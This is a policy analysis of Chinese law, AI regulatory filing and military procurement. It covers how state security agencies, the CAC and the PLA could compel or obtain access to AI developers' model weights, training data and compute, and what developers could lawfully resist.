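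The law defines a network operator as anyone who owns or manages a network or provides services through one, which includes cloud providers and AI companies with public chatbots. It doesn't define technical support, set a procedure for approving requests, or forbid companies from disclosing them.

Article 70 sets the penalty. CSET's translation accidentally leaves this article out, but Asia Growth Partners, a consultancy, has an English version. The NPC Standing Committee's text provides for an order to comply. If the company still refuses, or if the circumstances are serious, it must pay a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan, and the managers and staff directly responsible must each pay 10,000 to 100,000 yuan.

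The Data Security Law (数据安全法), in force since September 2021, covers how police and state security agencies obtain data to safeguard national security or investigate crime. Under article 35, as given in DigiChina's *Translation* (2021), they must go through "strict approval procedures" under state rules, and the organisations and individuals concerned must cooperate. The law doesn't describe those procedures, so a company can't tell from the statute who has to approve a request. Article 38 requires state bodies to stay within their legal duties when they collect data, to keep trade secrets confidential and not to pass data to others illegally.

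This law sets the same fines for refusal as the Cybersecurity Law, but the authorities can impose them together with the first order to comply. The maximum is 500,000 yuan (about $74,000), which is very little for a large AI company. This law also sets a maximum ten times as high for giving data to a foreign court or police force without Chinese approval, if the consequences are serious.

Neither law has a secrecy clause for these requests, but companies still aren't free to publish them. China's state secrets law lets officials classify secret matters in national security work and criminal investigations.

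### What each law reaches

Suppose the agencies approach the Nanjing developer from the mobilisation example about its unreleased model and its data. The table shows how each law would most plausibly apply to what they might want.

| Request | National Intelligence Law | Counter-Espionage Law | Cybersecurity Law | Data Security Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Yes, as materials for an intelligence task | Yes, as far as a case requires | Help with finding and extracting them | Yes, for national security or a criminal case |
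| User logs | Yes, as materials for an intelligence task | Yes, as far as a case requires | Help with searching and decrypting them | Yes, for national security or a criminal case |
| A copy of the weights | Arguable, as "necessary" support | Only if the case requires a copy | Help with copying, if another law allows it | Probably, because weights are data |
| Engineers to adapt the model | Yes for a short task, doubtful for a long project | Doubtful beyond help with a case | Yes for a short task, doubtful for a long project | No |

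User logs are the easiest to obtain. If police suspect that someone used a company's chatbot to write fraudulent messages, the conversations are ordinary evidence. The Cybersecurity Law requires operators to keep network logs for at least six months, and the Personal Information Protection Law lets companies process personal information without consent when they have a legal duty to do so. The company has better grounds to object if the police want every conversation from the past two years, since it can ask why one fraud case requires them all.

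The Counter-Espionage Law bans illegal possession of classified documents, and a training dataset scraped from the internet could include leaked ones. State security could then inspect the dataset and copy the relevant parts. A request for the whole dataset to train a ministry's own model would be much harder to connect with a case. Officials might argue that the model would itself protect national security, and the Data Security Law doesn't clearly rule out that argument.

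The main legal question for weights is whether a model counts as data. A weights file fits the Data Security Law's definition of data, which is any record of information in electronic or other form. The company might object that a model is software, which the revised mobilisation law lists separately from data. That objection is weak because the Data Security Law's definition depends on the form of a record and makes no exception for software.

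The company would do better to argue that the demand goes beyond what is necessary. If a state security agency suspects that foreign spies have stolen the weights, it may need the access logs and perhaps a copy of the file to compare with one found elsewhere. If it only wants to know whether the model reveals state secrets, officers can test the model on the company's premises. Neither purpose requires a copy that the agency can keep running afterwards.

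An intelligence agency that wants the model for its own analysts, say to sort through intercepted messages, has no case to investigate, so it would have to rely on the intelligence law and claim that a copy is "necessary support". "Support" can be read that way. The company could reply that article 16 of that law covers files, materials and items but doesn't mention data, while article 26 of the newer Counter-Espionage Law does. That is a reasonable argument about the wording, but the agency could avoid it by asking the company to run the model on its behalf.

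The help that agencies can demand from engineers is harder to define. Decrypting a file or searching a database is technical support in the ordinary sense. Spending six months removing a model's safeguards and training it to find weaknesses in foreign networks looks more like a development contract. Article 12 of the intelligence law supports this distinction. It lets agencies form cooperative relationships with companies and individuals and entrust work to them, which they would have little need to do if they could order any amount of work under article 14. Still, no article limits the hours of help that agencies can demand.

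### Can the PLA use these powers?

The National Intelligence Law lets military intelligence units directly ask for support, take materials and requisition premises on the same terms as state security. They cannot detain anyone who refuses, because the law gives only state security and the police the power to issue warnings and detain people.

The other three laws give the PLA much less power. The Counter-Espionage Law puts state security in charge and requires the relevant military departments to cooperate with it. The assistance duty in the Cybersecurity Law and the request rule in the Data Security Law cover only police and state security. A PLA procurement officer or a drone laboratory therefore cannot use any of the four laws to demand a model.

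An older and vaguer duty to assist does extend to the armed forces. Article 77 of the *National Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (DigiChina, 2015) requires citizens and organisations to give necessary support and assistance to state security, the police and "relevant military organs". An officer could cite it to a reluctant company, but the article doesn't specify what the military may ask for or how, and it has no penalty of its own. Article 13 makes people who neglect their national security duties liable "in accordance with law", so any punishment would have to come from other statutes.

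The PLA could also receive a model that another agency has obtained. Article 11 of the Counter-Espionage Law forbids this for material from counter-espionage work, unless the military recipient is also doing such work. The Data Security Law bars state bodies from passing data on illegally, but they can still make transfers that another rule permits. The intelligence law restricts sharing the least. It forbids officers to leak trade secrets, but it doesn't limit agencies to using material for the task they obtained it for, and it requires civilian and military agencies to work together. A military intelligence unit that obtained a model to translate intercepts could plausibly share it with other intelligence units. Giving it to a weapons designer would be harder to justify, although the developer would probably never find out.

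### Does article 7 create a duty to spy?

Murray Scot Tanner, an American specialist on Chinese security law, set out an early and influential version of the broad reading in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law* (2017). He argued that the law moved legal obligations "from defense to offense". The Counter-Espionage Law of 2014 had obliged companies to prevent and stop spying against China, while the new law obliged them to help China's own agencies collect intelligence.

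Tanner accepts that many of the individual powers were not new, since earlier laws already let officers examine records and requisition vehicles. Tanner objects that the law combines a broad duty with few safeguards. It doesn't define intelligence work in any detail or say whether simply declining to help counts as obstruction. It has no procedure for suspending an improper demand during review. Companies can complain, but perhaps only to the agency that made the demand. American companies, by contrast, have gone to federal court to challenge intelligence requests and the secrecy orders attached to them.

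Jeremy Daum, who edits the translation site China Law Translate, reads the law more narrowly. He treats article 7 as a general statement of duty that officials have to apply through the specific powers and limits in the rest of the law. He thinks quoting the article alone exaggerates a company's obligations.

The text gives Daum a good deal of support. The duty applies "in accordance with law", article 8 requires agencies to respect the rights and interests of organisations, and the penalty is for obstruction, not for failing to volunteer help. Such language is also common in Chinese statutes. The Counter-Espionage Law and the National Security Law both require citizens and organisations to support the authorities, so article 7 is less exceptional than its fame abroad suggests. It doesn't oblige a developer to send model weights to an agency that hasn't asked for them.

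The narrow reading is weaker once an agency makes a request. Even if "in accordance with law" means that officials need a specific power, article 14 of the same law provides one. Article 2 includes informing major state decisions in the agencies' work, so that work is broader than the intelligence on harmful acts with a foreign connection described in article 11, which some defenders of the law cite. An agency can request only what is "necessary", but it decides what that is until someone overrules it.

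Tanner reports that a May 2017 draft expressly listed "enterprises" among those who had to help, whereas the final text refers only to "organisations", state and Party organs, and citizens. The change probably didn't affect developers' obligations, because a company is an organisation in Chinese legal usage.

When Gu Bin of Beijing Foreign Studies University defended the National Intelligence Law in the Financial Times, The Diplomat's *The Real Danger of China’s National Intelligence Law* (2019) replied that there was a "bloody history" behind asking ordinary citizens to defend the state against unspecified threats. That history is a reason to distrust vague duties in general, but it is little help in deciding whether article 14 covers model weights.

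Together, the articles create a duty to help with a particular intelligence task on request. As Tanner argues, a company has no clear way to contest such a request before it complies. But Daum is right that article 7 alone doesn't entitle the state to everything a company owns.

### Huawei's legal opinion

Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, had to argue publicly about these laws when Western governments were deciding whether to trust its equipment. It commissioned an opinion from the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun and submitted it to the US communications regulator, according to the Financial Times. The opinion, from May 2018, concluded that Chinese authorities could not compel Huawei to put backdoors, eavesdropping facilities or other spyware in equipment it made or sold.

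Huawei then hired Clifford Chance, a London law firm, to review the work. Wccftech's *US Legal Expert* says the review generally agreed with Zhong Lun. Sinopsis, which saw the review, reports in *Lawfare by proxy* that it included a disclaimer saying it "should not be construed as constituting a legal opinion" on Chinese law. Huawei's publicity in Poland still called such advice "independent legal opinions". Sinopsis also objects that Zhong Lun's managing partner was a deputy Party secretary. That is a fair reason to doubt the firm's independence, but it doesn't identify an error in its legal reasoning.

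Donald Clarke, a specialist in Chinese law at George Washington University, analysed the opinion in detail and found it unconvincing. He also makes the broader argument that statutory limits don't determine what the state can make a company do. In remarks quoted in *Huawei*, an online commentary on the company, he says the government can apply "a whole variety of pressures" beyond criminal prosecution, and that China is "a Leninist state that does not recognize any limits to government power".

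The structure of the system supports much of this. The Counter-Espionage Law places counter-espionage work under the Party's centralised leadership. A developer also needs permits, state customers and founders who are free to travel. A fine of 500,000 yuan is trivial compared with losing any of these, so its size is a poor guide to how free a company is to refuse.

But Clarke's argument is about what the state could do if it chose to, not how often it does so. The statutes still matter. A city police officer who asks for a model without approval is in a weaker position than a ministry acting on a decision of the Party leadership, and a company might well refuse the officer. The statutory limits probably restrain junior or overreaching officials more than they restrain the leadership when it wants a particular model.

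Even if Zhong Lun was right, its conclusion would not help an AI developer much. The opinion dealt with secretly altering products, many of them for foreign customers. A developer can hand over an existing file from a server in Nanjing without building a backdoor, and the Data Security Law expressly covers obtaining data. Zhang Yesui, a Chinese vice foreign minister, said in 2019 that organisations were obliged to assist national intelligence work, but that China asked its companies to obey local laws while abroad. A developer that kept its weights in Singapore could cite that statement, but if its staff in China could still copy the weights, an agency would ask them for a copy.

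### What a company could resist

A developer that wanted to protect its model would do best not to refuse outright. It could ask which law the officers were using, check their papers and approval, and offer something narrower, such as extracts from a dataset or supervised tests on its own machines. These are ordinary objections under the Counter-Espionage Law, which limits officers to what the task requires. They are weaker against a request under article 14 of the intelligence law, for which officers may have no approval document to show.

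If the officers insist, the company can refuse and later contest the penalty under the Counter-Espionage Law, first through an official review and then in court. The people who decide to refuse run a larger risk than the company. Under China's Criminal Law, deliberately obstructing state security or the police in national security work can bring up to three years in prison if the consequences are serious, even without violence or threats. Tanner adds that 2016 rules on lawyers punish statements or actions that threaten national security, which may make a company's counsel reluctant to fight.

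The agency may also bypass the company, because the duties to assist apply to citizens as well as organisations. Tanner warns that officials could approach a company's staff individually, and NCSC (2023), the US government's counterintelligence centre, gives a similar warning about Chinese nationals who work for American companies in China. An engineer with access to a model's weights could be asked to copy them and legally barred from telling the employer. The engineer could object that the weights belong to the company and that the agency should ask the company for them, but would have to argue this alone and might not be allowed to consult the company's lawyers.

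## What do China's AI regulators already see of models and training data?

Anyone who offers a chatbot to the Chinese public has to describe its training data to the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), and let officials test the model before launch. The published procedures don't require providers to hand over the weights. Models that a company uses only internally mostly don't go through this process, so regulators may know least about the models a developer considers too dangerous to release.

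The main rules are in the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which the CAC and six other central government bodies issued together. They cover services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China, whether people use them through an app or through a programming interface (API) that other software can call.

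### Filing and testing before launch

Article 17 of the Interim Measures requires services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people to complete an algorithm filing and a security assessment. In practice, this covers nearly every public chatbot and image generator.

Algorithm filing began in March 2022 with recommendation algorithms. Within ten working days of starting the service, the provider reports its name, the form of the service, its field of use, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment and the text it proposes to publish. Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, found in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* that this step was largely a formality. Bit Wise interviewed Chinese lawyers who had taken AI companies through the process between April and June 2024.

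The security assessment has grown into a separate and much harder procedure, which the lawyers call large-model filing. The company submits a security self-assessment, its service agreement, its data-labelling rules, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions, and opens test accounts for the provincial cyberspace office. Officials, or possibly outside agencies working for them, then test the model with questions. If they don't like the answers, the company adjusts the model and they test it again. Sabio (2026), in *The Complete Guide to China’s AIGC Registration*, adds that a national review follows the provincial one and that companies must supply extensive evidence of where their training data came from and whether they obtained it legally. Sabio's firm sells help with such filings, so it has some reason to stress the difficulty, but the account fits what the lawyers said.

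Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang has written that many companies merely register their assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan argues that regulators turned registration into something closer to licensing by withholding acceptance until a model satisfied them. Bit Wise's interviews support Sheehan's view, as they indicate that officials test models before launch and can keep them offline. A company waiting for acceptance has a strong reason to give officials more than the rules require.

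An app that just calls a model that has already been filed needs only a lighter registration with the local office. Sabio lists the requirements as a product description, proof of the model's filing, an account of how data move through the system, and test access. A company that fine-tunes the model, or runs an open-weight model itself for the public, will probably have to make a full filing.

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed filing and 955 apps had registered, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). At the end of 2025 the totals were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Regulators accepted about 500 filings in the first ten months of 2026, more than the 446 they accepted in all of 2025. One lawyer told Bit Wise in 2024 that the agency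 was already struggling with the volume, so officials probably do not examine every model closely.

### What inspectors can ask for

Article 19 lets the "relevant departments" inspect a service after launch. On request, the provider must explain the source, scale and type of its training data, its labelling rules and how its algorithm works, and must give "necessary" technical, data and other support. A widely used English translation lists "models" among the things to explain, but the Chinese text has 规模, which means scale. The article therefore gives inspectors less explicit access to models than English readers might think.

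A company that refuses faces penalties under the cybersecurity, data and personal information laws. If those laws set no penalty, regulators can issue a warning, order the company to comply and, if it still refuses, suspend the service. Suspension would hurt a company that depends on its chatbot for revenue far more than a fine would.

| Stage | Access to the model | Information on training data | Weights |
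|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm filing | Type of algorithm and a self-assessment | Little or none | Not requested |
| Large-model filing | Test accounts, test questions and blocked keywords | Evidence on sources, legality, quality and labelling | Not among the usual documents |
| Registration of an app | Test account for the app | Mainly the app's own data and knowledge sources | Not among the usual documents |
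| Inspection | Explanation of the algorithm and technical support | Source, scale and type, with data support if necessary | Not mentioned, but not excluded |

An inspector could argue that "data support" includes a model's weights, because weights count as data under the Data Security Law. But the support has to be necessary for inspecting a service, and a test account will usually show how the service behaves. The inspector would have a better case for demanding the weights if the company seemed to have replaced the model on file with a different one. Even then, staff could compare the two files on the company's own machines. No public case shows a Chinese AI regulator taking a copy of a developer's weights.

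### How closely officials look at the data

Two national standards on training data took effect on 1 November 2025. One, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), sets out safety requirements for public generative AI services and supports the filing process. Before a provider collects data from a source, it must check a random sample. If more than 5 per cent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", it may not use the source. It must check the data again after collection. It must also keep records of the data it collected itself, contracts for the data it bought, and proof of permission for any user conversations it trains on.

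The standard suggests that, for each kind of training data, such as text or images, assessors check at least 4,000 items by hand and at least 10 per cent of the total automatically. At least 96 per cent of the items checked by hand must pass, and 98 per cent of those checked automatically. An outside assessor who followed this method would need access to a large part of the dataset.

Normally, though, the provider does the sampling. The standard builds on a 2024 technical document, AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*, under which providers assess themselves and submit a report when they file. Regulators then see the results rather than the data, unless they repeat the checks. The "GB/T" in the standard's number means it is recommended rather than mandatory, although a company that ignored it would have trouble with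 its filing.

The companion standard, GB/T 45652, deals specifically with how providers collect, clean and use data for pre-training and fine-tuning.

The main standard lists 31 risks, most of them about content, such as subversion, separatism, discrimination, and breaches of copyright or privacy. None is specifically about a model's ability to help with cyberattacks or design a biological weapon. A model could therefore pass by giving acceptable answers 90 per cent of the time while officials learned little about its most dangerous capabilities.

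### Models outside the rules

Article 2 of the Interim Measures exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. An internal coding assistant or an unreleased research model therefore needs no filing. The Measures also do not apply to a service that a Chinese company offers only abroad.

The line is less clear for products sold to other businesses. Industry insiders told Bit Wise that officials sometimes read "public" broadly enough to include them, and Sabio advises companies to check each case with the local office. The line is also unclear for developers who publish a model's weights without running a service, although regulators can download those weights like anyone else.

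The Nanjing developer from the earlier examples would have to file its public chatbot but not the model it is withholding. The CAC would have no test account for that model and no report on its training data. This limits what the government learns about the model, but it also means no AI regulator checks whether the company has sound reasons for withholding it or guards the weights well. The police and state security can still use the Cybersecurity Law's duty to assist, which doesn't depend on whether a product is public.

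### What changed in 2025 and 2026

In October 2025, the legislature added a clause on AI to the Cybersecurity Law. The clause, in article 20, commits the state to supporting AI research, training-data resources and computing power, and to strengthening risk assessment and security supervision. In *Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence Through Rule of Law*, translated in Cowhig (2026), the law scholar Zou Xuegeng says that the clause puts into statute an approach previously spread across several regulations. It gives future regulations on AI supervision a firmer basis, but it gives no agency a new right to see a model.

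New rules on AI that imitates human companions took effect on 15 July 2026. *人工智能月刊* (2026), a digest of official notices by the Chinese law firm Merits & Tree, says the rules limit the personal information such services collect and make providers responsible for reviewing their algorithms and the ethics of their products. The same month, the CAC announced filings for seven AI services that run on phones, including Apple's and Samsung's, so filing extends to foreign companies and to models on users' own devices.

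Enforcement has also become more visible. A CAC campaign that began in April 2026 targeted missing filings, weak safety filters, poisoned training data and unlabelled AI content. In its first phase, officials took action against more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products, and removed nine open-source datasets. In Zhejiang, the home province of Alibaba and DeepSeek, officials also ordered improvements to training data safety. The published totals don't separate these violations, so they don't show how often inspectors examined a developer's dataset rather than taking an unfiled app offline.

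### A general AI law is still a proposal

China has no general AI law, as Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) notes. The State Council announced in 2023 that it would work towards one, according to DigiChina's *Forum* (2023). In March 2026 the justice minister was still promising faster research on AI legislation, according to Xinhua's *China to accelerate legislative research on AI, low-altitude economy* (2026). The Caixin article reports that on 3 November Wang Ruomeng, an official of the state planning agency, promised to speed up a comprehensive law, along with legislation on data, computing power and algorithms.

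Scholars have filled the gap with their own drafts, which have no legal force. The best known is *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People’s Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024). Its most relevant provision for compelled access is article 16, on computing power. If a data centre's operation runs into "significant risks" or its operator can no longer run it, provincial or national AI authorities could appoint another operator or arrange a takeover.

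The article's stated purpose is to keep the service running, and it doesn't mention the military. But it would let officials change who controls a cluster without declaring mobilisation, and the phrase "significant risks" is vague. If the legislature adopted something similar, developers would want to know who could be appointed as the new operator and whether that operator could open the files stored on the cluster. In October 2026 scholars at Zhejiang University published another draft, but the government has not said which ideas it will use.

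### From the regulator to the security services and the PLA

Article 19 of the Interim Measures also requires everyone who takes part in an assessment or inspection, including outside testing bodies, to keep confidential any trade secrets and personal information a developer discloses. They must not leak this information or "unlawfully" provide it to others, so a transfer with a legal basis isn't a breach. The Measures don't list the acceptable bases or require anyone to tell the developer about a transfer.

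The police may not need a transfer. Article 16 names public security among the departments that supervise generative AI, so the police can carry out their own inspections within their duties. But Bit Wise found that, in practice, the CAC alone ran the filing system.

State security isn't on that list. But the intelligence law requires state organs as well as companies to assist, so a state security bureau or military intelligence unit could ask the CAC for a developer's file if it needed the file for an intelligence task. If the CAC handed it over, it could reasonably say it had done so lawfully.

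The rest of the PLA has a weaker claim, because it can't use the intelligence law and the Interim Measures give it no role. The Cybersecurity Law also lets authorities use information they obtain while protecting network security only for that purpose. A developer could argue that giving its records to weapons designers would violate this rule and the Data Security Law's limits on state bodies. The CAC might reply, though, that reviewing a chatbot's answers isn't network security work.

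These limits could change without a new AI law. Regulations under the revised mobilisation law could add the CAC's records to the mobilisation data system, and general rules on sharing data between government departments may already allow some exchanges. The CAC's website shows that it is also the office of a Party commission, so the Party leadership could ask it for a file without going through another ministry.

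There is no public evidence that the CAC has passed a developer's filing, test account or training data to state security or the PLA, or that it has refused to. Such exchanges would normally stay confidential, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence either way.

The PLA could learn from a filing which company had trained on, say, satellite images or naval engineering texts, and it could try the model through a test account. But neither the filing nor the account would let it run the model on its own servers or remove the safeguards. It would still have to go to the developer for that.

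## How does the Chinese military obtain civilian AI in practice?

The PLA mostly buys civilian AI or downloads it for free. Its published contracts go to state defence groups, universities and many small private firms. Since early 2025, many of its suppliers have worked with models that DeepSeek, Alibaba and other developers had already put online. There is no public record of the PLA or any other Chinese authority forcing a developer to hand over model weights, compute or training data. That is fairly good evidence that compute has not been seized, because customers would notice if a data centre went offline, but poor evidence about weights, which can be copied without disrupting service.

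### Who wins the contracts

*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), a study from Georgetown University's CSET, covers 2,857 AI-related contract award notices that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. Each notice names the winner and usually gives the price. The researchers identified the notices with keyword searches and a language model, used language models again to extract names and prices, and checked a sample by hand. They defined "AI-related" broadly, so the contracts include drones, robots and virtual reality as well as language models.

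In all, 3,789 organisations bid and 1,560 won at least one contract. The researchers looked more closely at the 338 that won two or more, sorting them by the ownership each reported.

| Type of supplier | Number | Total value | Average contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned enterprises | 40 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Universities and research institutes | 55 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |
| Companies that report no state ownership | 243 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |

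The values exclude contracts with no published price, which account for more than a fifth of the contracts won by companies and more than a third of those won by universities and institutes.

Private companies make up 72 per cent of the repeat suppliers. They won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups, but only about a quarter of the money. State-owned enterprises and research bodies with defence ties make up 11 of the top 15 suppliers. The only private company with 20 or more contracts was iFlytek Digital, which has close links to the speech-recognition company iFlytek. iFlytek has long supplied the state's surveillance programmes.

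Research institutions won 423 contracts. Almost half went to the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group of universities that work closely with the PLA. Ordinary civilian universities also won contracts, including 15 for Shanghai Jiao Tong University and seven for Tsinghua. One of Tsinghua's was for software that generates virtual targets for drones. East China Normal University, which an Australian tracker of military links rates as low risk, won five.

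Suppliers have commercial reasons to bid. According to McFaul and colleagues, a company that completes a public contract may get access to invitation-only work with better margins, and registered suppliers receive subsidies and a boost to their reputation. The drone maker Sichuan Tengden went as far as selling a combat drone to the PLA Rocket Force without needing to be compelled. A former designer of military aircraft founded the company in 2016, and two provincial-level governments invested in it.

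These contracts are weaker evidence of how the PLA treats the companies that train the most capable models. Only five of the 331 repeat suppliers with a known headquarters are in Zhejiang, the home province of Alibaba and DeepSeek. The study's coverage also ends in December 2024, just before DeepSeek's R1 model made the company famous.

### What published tenders leave out

The contract data omit classified purchases and anything the PLA obtains without a contract. The notices with prices total $535.5 million over two years, a tiny share of a military budget of several hundred billion dollars a year. McFaul and colleagues think the notices almost certainly understate what the military buys.

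The extent of competition between private and state-owned companies is also uncertain. Private companies won 61 per cent of the contracts on which they appear as bidders, and state-owned enterprises won 63 per cent. But each notice names only the three most competitive bidders, so the true win rates for both groups are probably lower. Because the researchers relied on companies' own descriptions, they expect many of the "private" suppliers to have indirect or hidden ties to the state.

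Award notices give little detail about the product, but requests for proposals describe what a military unit wants. *China's Military AI Wish List* (2026), by Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, examines more than 9,000 of these requests from the same two years. Units asked openly for deepfake generators, systems to find American ships and submarines, and tools to recover deleted data. Most budgets were small, deadlines were often three to six months, and none of the requests was for a major weapons system.

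The researchers think the PLA published so much detail to reach commercial vendors that had never worked with it. That is plausible, since the PLA would need a reason to release information that also showed foreign analysts what it lacked. But the requests are no longer online, and because the documents are sensitive, the researchers don't cite them individually, so other analysts can't easily check this interpretation.

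### Open-weight models and the firms that install them

By 2025, military units were regularly requesting commercial models by name. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes an August 2025 request for a DeepSeek-based system to translate, draft documents, analyse flight paths and compare images. Other units wanted DeepSeek to help command groups of unmanned vehicles or to support "psychological attack". A Reuters report in the Taipei Times (2025) counted a dozen PLA tenders that year that indicated the use of DeepSeek, and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* found dozens of DeepSeek tenders within six months.

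These projects don't need DeepSeek's help, because the model's weights are on public websites. A contractor's engineer can download them, install the model on servers inside the unit's closed network, connect it to the unit's documents and train it further on military examples. DeepSeek signs nothing and may never hear about the project. It can't see what users ask, switch the model off or restore safeguards that the contractor has removed. The PLA pays for the contractor's labour and for hardware, but not for the model.

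Licence terms do little to prevent military use. DeepSeek's model licence of October 2023 prohibited it, but the company released R1 under the MIT licence, a standard open-source licence with no such restriction. To enforce the earlier terms, DeepSeek would have had to discover a breach inside a closed military network and then sue an army supplier.

Chinese military researchers have used foreign models in much the same way. Recorded Future (2025), a threat-intelligence company, judged that the PLA and the defence industry had very likely adapted both foreign and Chinese models for intelligence work. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) reports that Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found military researchers training their own systems on the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Neither company was under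 a Chinese order to help, so the PLA's use of a model is not evidence that its developer cooperated.

The companies that cooperate are often obscure. In *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push* (2026), the policy analyst Charles Sun describes Shanxi 100 Trust Information Technology, a 266-person firm cleared for classified projects. It won some of the PLA's largest contracts for installing DeepSeek. On 8 February 2026, the procurement department of the PLA's Cyberspace Force announced that the company had submitted false documents in a bid, and banned it, its legal representative and its bidding agent from all military procurement for a year.

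Sun argues that such firms win because the model is free, so bidders compete on how quickly they can adapt and install it. He adds that the purge of more than 100 senior officers has disrupted the personal connections that established suppliers relied on. The pressure to move quickly also tempts firms to exaggerate what they can deliver. The 100 Trust case therefore casts doubt on how many of the systems in the tenders work. The PLA disciplined the firm as any large customer might, with a penalty that only hurts a company that wants more contracts.

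Sun overstates his case when he writes that private firms deliver most of the military's AI. He cites the Georgetown figure that nearly three-quarters of suppliers are private, but this covers only suppliers that won more than one contract, and the state-owned enterprises among them won more than twice as much money as the private firms. His claim is more convincing for language models. He cites a Jamestown analysis of DeepSeek tenders, which found that private companies won most of the contracts to install the model.

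### Contact with the developers themselves

According to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), two committees of the US House of Representatives reported in November 2026 that Zhipu, a leading AI developer, had received several visits at its Beijing head office from people linked to one of the Chinese military's cyber intelligence units, the latest in August. The committees concluded with "moderate confidence" that the unit had a line of contact to Zhipu.

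The committees didn't report what the visitors discussed. The visitors could have been negotiating a contract, asking for technical advice or demanding a model. They could have made a request under the intelligence law, since intelligence officers have the strongest legal claim of anyone in the armed forces to a company's help in peacetime, but an outside observer couldn't tell that from a sales meeting.

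The committees' procurement evidence is firmer, though it shows less about Zhipu's role. In October 2024, a military unit wanted Zhipu's GLM models on an office network where it could adapt them. Zhipu had published the weights of some GLM models by then, so a contractor could have done the work without Zhipu. *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026), a news summary from ChinaTechNews.com, reports that the military also explored DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi and MiniMax models for software development on isolated networks.

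The committees also cite a notice dated 10 July for a cyber range, a network on which personnel practise attack and defence. The notice specified DeepSeek for "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". McFaul and Bresnick quote the same two phrases from a March 2025 notice by a unit in Anhui province, so both notices may be for the same project. The committees didn't identify a live operation in which the military had used DeepSeek.

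### Chips and computing time

The PLA also buys or rents compute. McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026. In May 2025, a PLA laboratory asked for 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which the United States bans from export to China, for research using DeepSeek and Qwen models. Most units wanted chips for their own premises, but some looked for cloud capacity. In July 2024, one unit asked for 10 million core hours on a supercomputer, with access to Nvidia V100 or A100 chips.

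A core hour is one processor core running for one hour, so 10,000 cores would take about six weeks to supply that amount. A private cloud provider could fill such an order without interrupting most of its customers. Requests like these suggest that units that need computing power turn to the market first, even for chips that are hard to get. They don't show whether the PLA received the hardware or how much it uses.

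### Pressure without a legal order

A developer may also feel obliged to help without receiving an order. The state can pressure developers in several ways, although most of the evidence concerns pressure for other aims, such as censorship or keeping technology in China.

Party committees are the most widespread possible channel. The Party expects any company with three or more Party members to form a Party organisation, and the Company Law requires the company to provide the necessary conditions for its activities. Under the Party charter, a Party organisation in a private company promotes Party policy and supervises compliance with the law. The charter doesn't give it the power to decide major business questions that Party organisations have in state-owned enterprises. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu all have Party committees, but there is no public example of one asking for a model on the PLA's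 behalf.

State investors also hold small stakes with special rights, often called golden shares. In 2021, a company backed by a fund linked to the CAC, the internet regulator, took 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and appointed one of its three directors. A related investor took 1 per cent of an Alibaba media subsidiary in 2023. Both companies train leading AI models, but these investments were in businesses that distribute news and video, and officials seem mainly to have wanted influence over content. A director can ask questions about a model and vote on plans for it, but can't simply take a copy for another part of the state.

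*Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path* (Cheng and Lim, 2025) examines companies' constitutions, procurement contracts and policy documents, with case studies that include Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and iFlytek. Cheng and Lim find that the state usually holds a minority stake in AI companies and influences strategy through board seats and preferred shares, while private managers, often the founders, run the business day to day. This is good evidence of who has formal control, but company constitutions don't record informal contact such as phone calls. Cheng and Lim acknowledge that public documents can't capture every channel of state influence.

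They also find that local governments rely more on subsidies, tax breaks and grants than on rigid enforcement to bring AI companies into line with national goals. Several cities issue vouchers that pay part of a company's bill for computing power. A developer that depends on such support has a reason to agree to officials' requests. But it is an inference that this support helps the military gain access to civilian AI, because the programmes' stated purpose is to promote the local AI industry.

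Sun makes the link more directly, arguing that American chip restrictions have pushed companies towards Huawei's hardware and made them more dependent on the state, so they take military contracts to prove their loyalty. He shows that 100 Trust advertises its Chinese components, but he doesn't identify a company that lost access to chips after it turned down military work. A simpler explanation is that many of the PLA documents McFaul and Bresnick reviewed require domestic technology, so a supplier would need Huawei's chips to win the contract whatever its political motives.

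Chinese government agencies have begun to require leading AI staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get approval before going abroad, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026). The report relies on anonymous sources. Reuters couldn't immediately verify it, according to Ghosh's *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek* (2026).

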